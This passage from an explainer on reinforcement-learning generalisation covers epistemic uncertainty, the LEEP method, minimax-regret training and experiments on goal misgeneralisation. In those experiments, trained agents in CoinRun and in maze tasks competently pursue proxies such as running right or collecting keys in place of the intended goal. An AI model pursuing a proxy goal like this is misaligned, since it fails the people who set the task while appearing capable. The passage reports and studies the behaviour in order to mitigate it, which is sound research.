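| Finger Turn and Reacher, images | 30 | 10 | Clear improvement, at least on Finger Turn |

Images may benefit more because they contain more details that can match the right action by chance. But the two versions of the robot tasks also differed in their training algorithms and numbers of contexts, so we can't confirm this from the table. The ViZDoom test went beyond the training distribution, since the vest could be in any of 14 positions instead of the four used in training.

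In most of these tasks, the agent has to reach a particular place or position, so the results may not extend to other kinds of task. The 2024 version of the paper also reported an improvement on Procgen, but the later version contains no Procgen results.

### Acting as if certain

In an unfamiliar environment, an agent may also fail to account for its own uncertainty. The ERM policy acts as if only the N training environments existed. When a test history is merely unlikely in all of them, Bayes' rule concentrates the posterior on the environments that fit best, even though the true one isn't among them. In the binary-code example, this made the policy treat a new code as a garbled version of a training code. When the history is impossible in every training environment, Bayes' rule gives 0/0, so the posterior is undefined.

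Ghosh and colleagues describe the problem the agent should solve as an epistemic POMDP. Each episode begins with a random draw from the environments consistent with the training data, weighted by posterior probability, and the agent doesn't observe which one it is in. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected reward in this artificial problem equals its expected reward at test time. Even an agent that sees the complete state therefore can't see the whole problem, because limited training hasn't taught it what every state implies.

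In a clothing-label task, a DQN agent kept repeating its first guess as if it were certain. Ignoring uncertainty in this way loses points. Suppose the training data support two labels for a new picture, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent has 20 guesses and loses a point for each wrong one. Repeating the likelier label loses 2 points on average, because all 20 guesses are wrong one time in ten. Switching after a miss loses only 0.1 points on average.

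An agent with no memory can't tell that it has already guessed. Its best policy is to choose labels at random, with probabilities in proportion to the square roots of their posterior probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \sqrt{p(y\mid x)}.$$

In this example, it chooses the likelier label 75% of the time and loses about 0.6 points on average. Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose methods that add the same amount of randomness to every decision can be arbitrarily worse than the Bayes-optimal policy, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is about the particular environment.

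The LEEP method trains four policies, each on a different random resample of the training levels. To combine them, it takes the highest probability that any of the four gives each action, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. If some policies always go left in a given state and the others always go right, the combined policy goes each way half the time. During training, LEEP penalises each policy for departing from the combined policy.

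Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO on four Procgen games, using 200 training levels and five seeds. LEEP scored higher on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test score fell during training and ended below that of the initial random policy, a decline that LEEP avoided. Four policies trained without LEEP's penalty did better than PPO but not as well as LEEP, so having several policies doesn't explain the whole improvement. They acknowledge that four resamples are a crude approximation of the posterior.

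An agent can also explore at test time. Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, who had proposed the overlap assumption, worked on this with Itai Lavie in 2023. According to the later Explore-Go paper, their agent explores a new environment until it reaches a state from which it can confidently complete the task. This can help only if such a state exists and the agent's confidence is justified.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

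Some agents remain skilful in new environments but appear to use their skills for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with modified Procgen games. In CoinRun, the agent has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

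This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent acts capably but as if it were maximising a different reward from the one used in training. In a failure of capability, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. Describing the apparent goal requires some interpretation, since "run right" and "run to the tall wall" both fit the agent's behaviour in the training levels. Further experiments favoured "run right". The agent didn't ignore the coin entirely, since it missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

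In one experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. The training reward doesn't determine whether the gem was the right choice, because the goal in every training maze was both yellow and a line.

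An agent can also learn to treat a means to reward as a goal in itself. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

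A few informative training levels can help. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure rate. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why an even smaller share may not be enough. Suppose the total reward per maze lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner has an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce this policy.

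If the cheese is always elsewhere at test time, the policy can fail in every maze. The prior ratio C is then 100, so a shortfall of 0.01 in training can become a shortfall of 1 at test time. If no training maze has the cheese elsewhere, C is infinite, and even perfect training performance gives no guarantee about test performance.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of informative levels from 0.001% to 10% in three maze tasks. Ordinary training on a fixed distribution needed about 10% in the corner task and in a version of the keys-and-chests task. About 1% was enough in the third task, where the cheese and a dish were in the same place in most training mazes but in different places at test time.

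Researchers have also studied training against an adversary that selects the levels where the policy has the highest regret relative to the best policy for that level. If the policy can see which level it is in, and training brings its worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, its expected reward is within ε of the best possible in every level. This guarantee covers every environment and does not require D to be finite, because the adversary can choose any level for training. It does require developers to be able to build every relevant level and score the agent correctly in it.

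Practical versions only approximate this adversary. One replays the sampled levels with the highest estimated regret, and another also edits them. All the versions tested avoided goal misgeneralisation in the corner task when 1% of training levels were informative. The strongest version combined editing with an exact calculation of the best possible score, and it was robust in all three tasks for every positive share of informative levels tested. When the training distribution contained no informative levels, editing could prevent goal misgeneralisation only if the edits could create informative levels.

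Without the exact calculation, editing did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests task. The adversary estimated the best possible score in a level from the highest score any agent had achieved there during training. Agents rarely scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated their regret in those levels, where they would have learned the most.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether agents' behaviour in states they never met in training is predictable. They trained 108 agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned two in sequence. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of objects from a set of 24, with 100 episodes per pair. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that had never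 occurred in training.

Brown and Young tried to summarise each agent's choices by giving every object a single score, with higher scores for objects the agent was more likely to choose. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the data and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The training reward did not require agents to choose this consistently between unfamiliar objects.

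The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. Agents trained on one goal and then another often still preferred features of the first, even if the second lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to prefer it more strongly and learned less about the second goal's other feature. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change the agents' final preferences.

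Shape generally influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour, whereas the agent in Langosco and colleagues' experiment usually followed colour. The feature that carries over therefore depends on the details of the training and the objects. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. The model fitted their agents well and extended to other types of training sequence, but all their evidence comes from small mazes.

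### Why agents can succeed when the overlap constant is infinite

Agents in several of these experiments improved in unreachable contexts, where D is infinite and the stability theorem gives no guarantee. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the lower bounds allow the right actions in different environments to be unrelated, whereas in Four Rooms the same rule of going through the doorways towards the goal works in every layout.

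A network can use such a rule because it often responds similarly to similar inputs. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu argued that two states can be unreachable from each other and still have nearly the same representation inside the network. The features of such states overlap, so what the agent learns in one also affects its behaviour in the other. The frozen-layer experiment supports this explanation, since the improvement came from the layers that represent the state.

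A network's tendency to act similarly in states it treats as similar helps if those similarities match the task. This tendency can get an agent through a new arrangement of doorways, but it also leads the agent to the end of a level after the coin has moved. It wouldn't help at all in the serial-number mazes, because similarities between the numbers are uninformative.

Success in unreachable contexts is therefore evidence that the tested environments share a structure the network has learned to use. It doesn't guarantee success in the next environment, which may lack that structure. As with the 1,000 fresh mazes, testing a finished agent on new environments from the same generator gives a bound only on its average performance.
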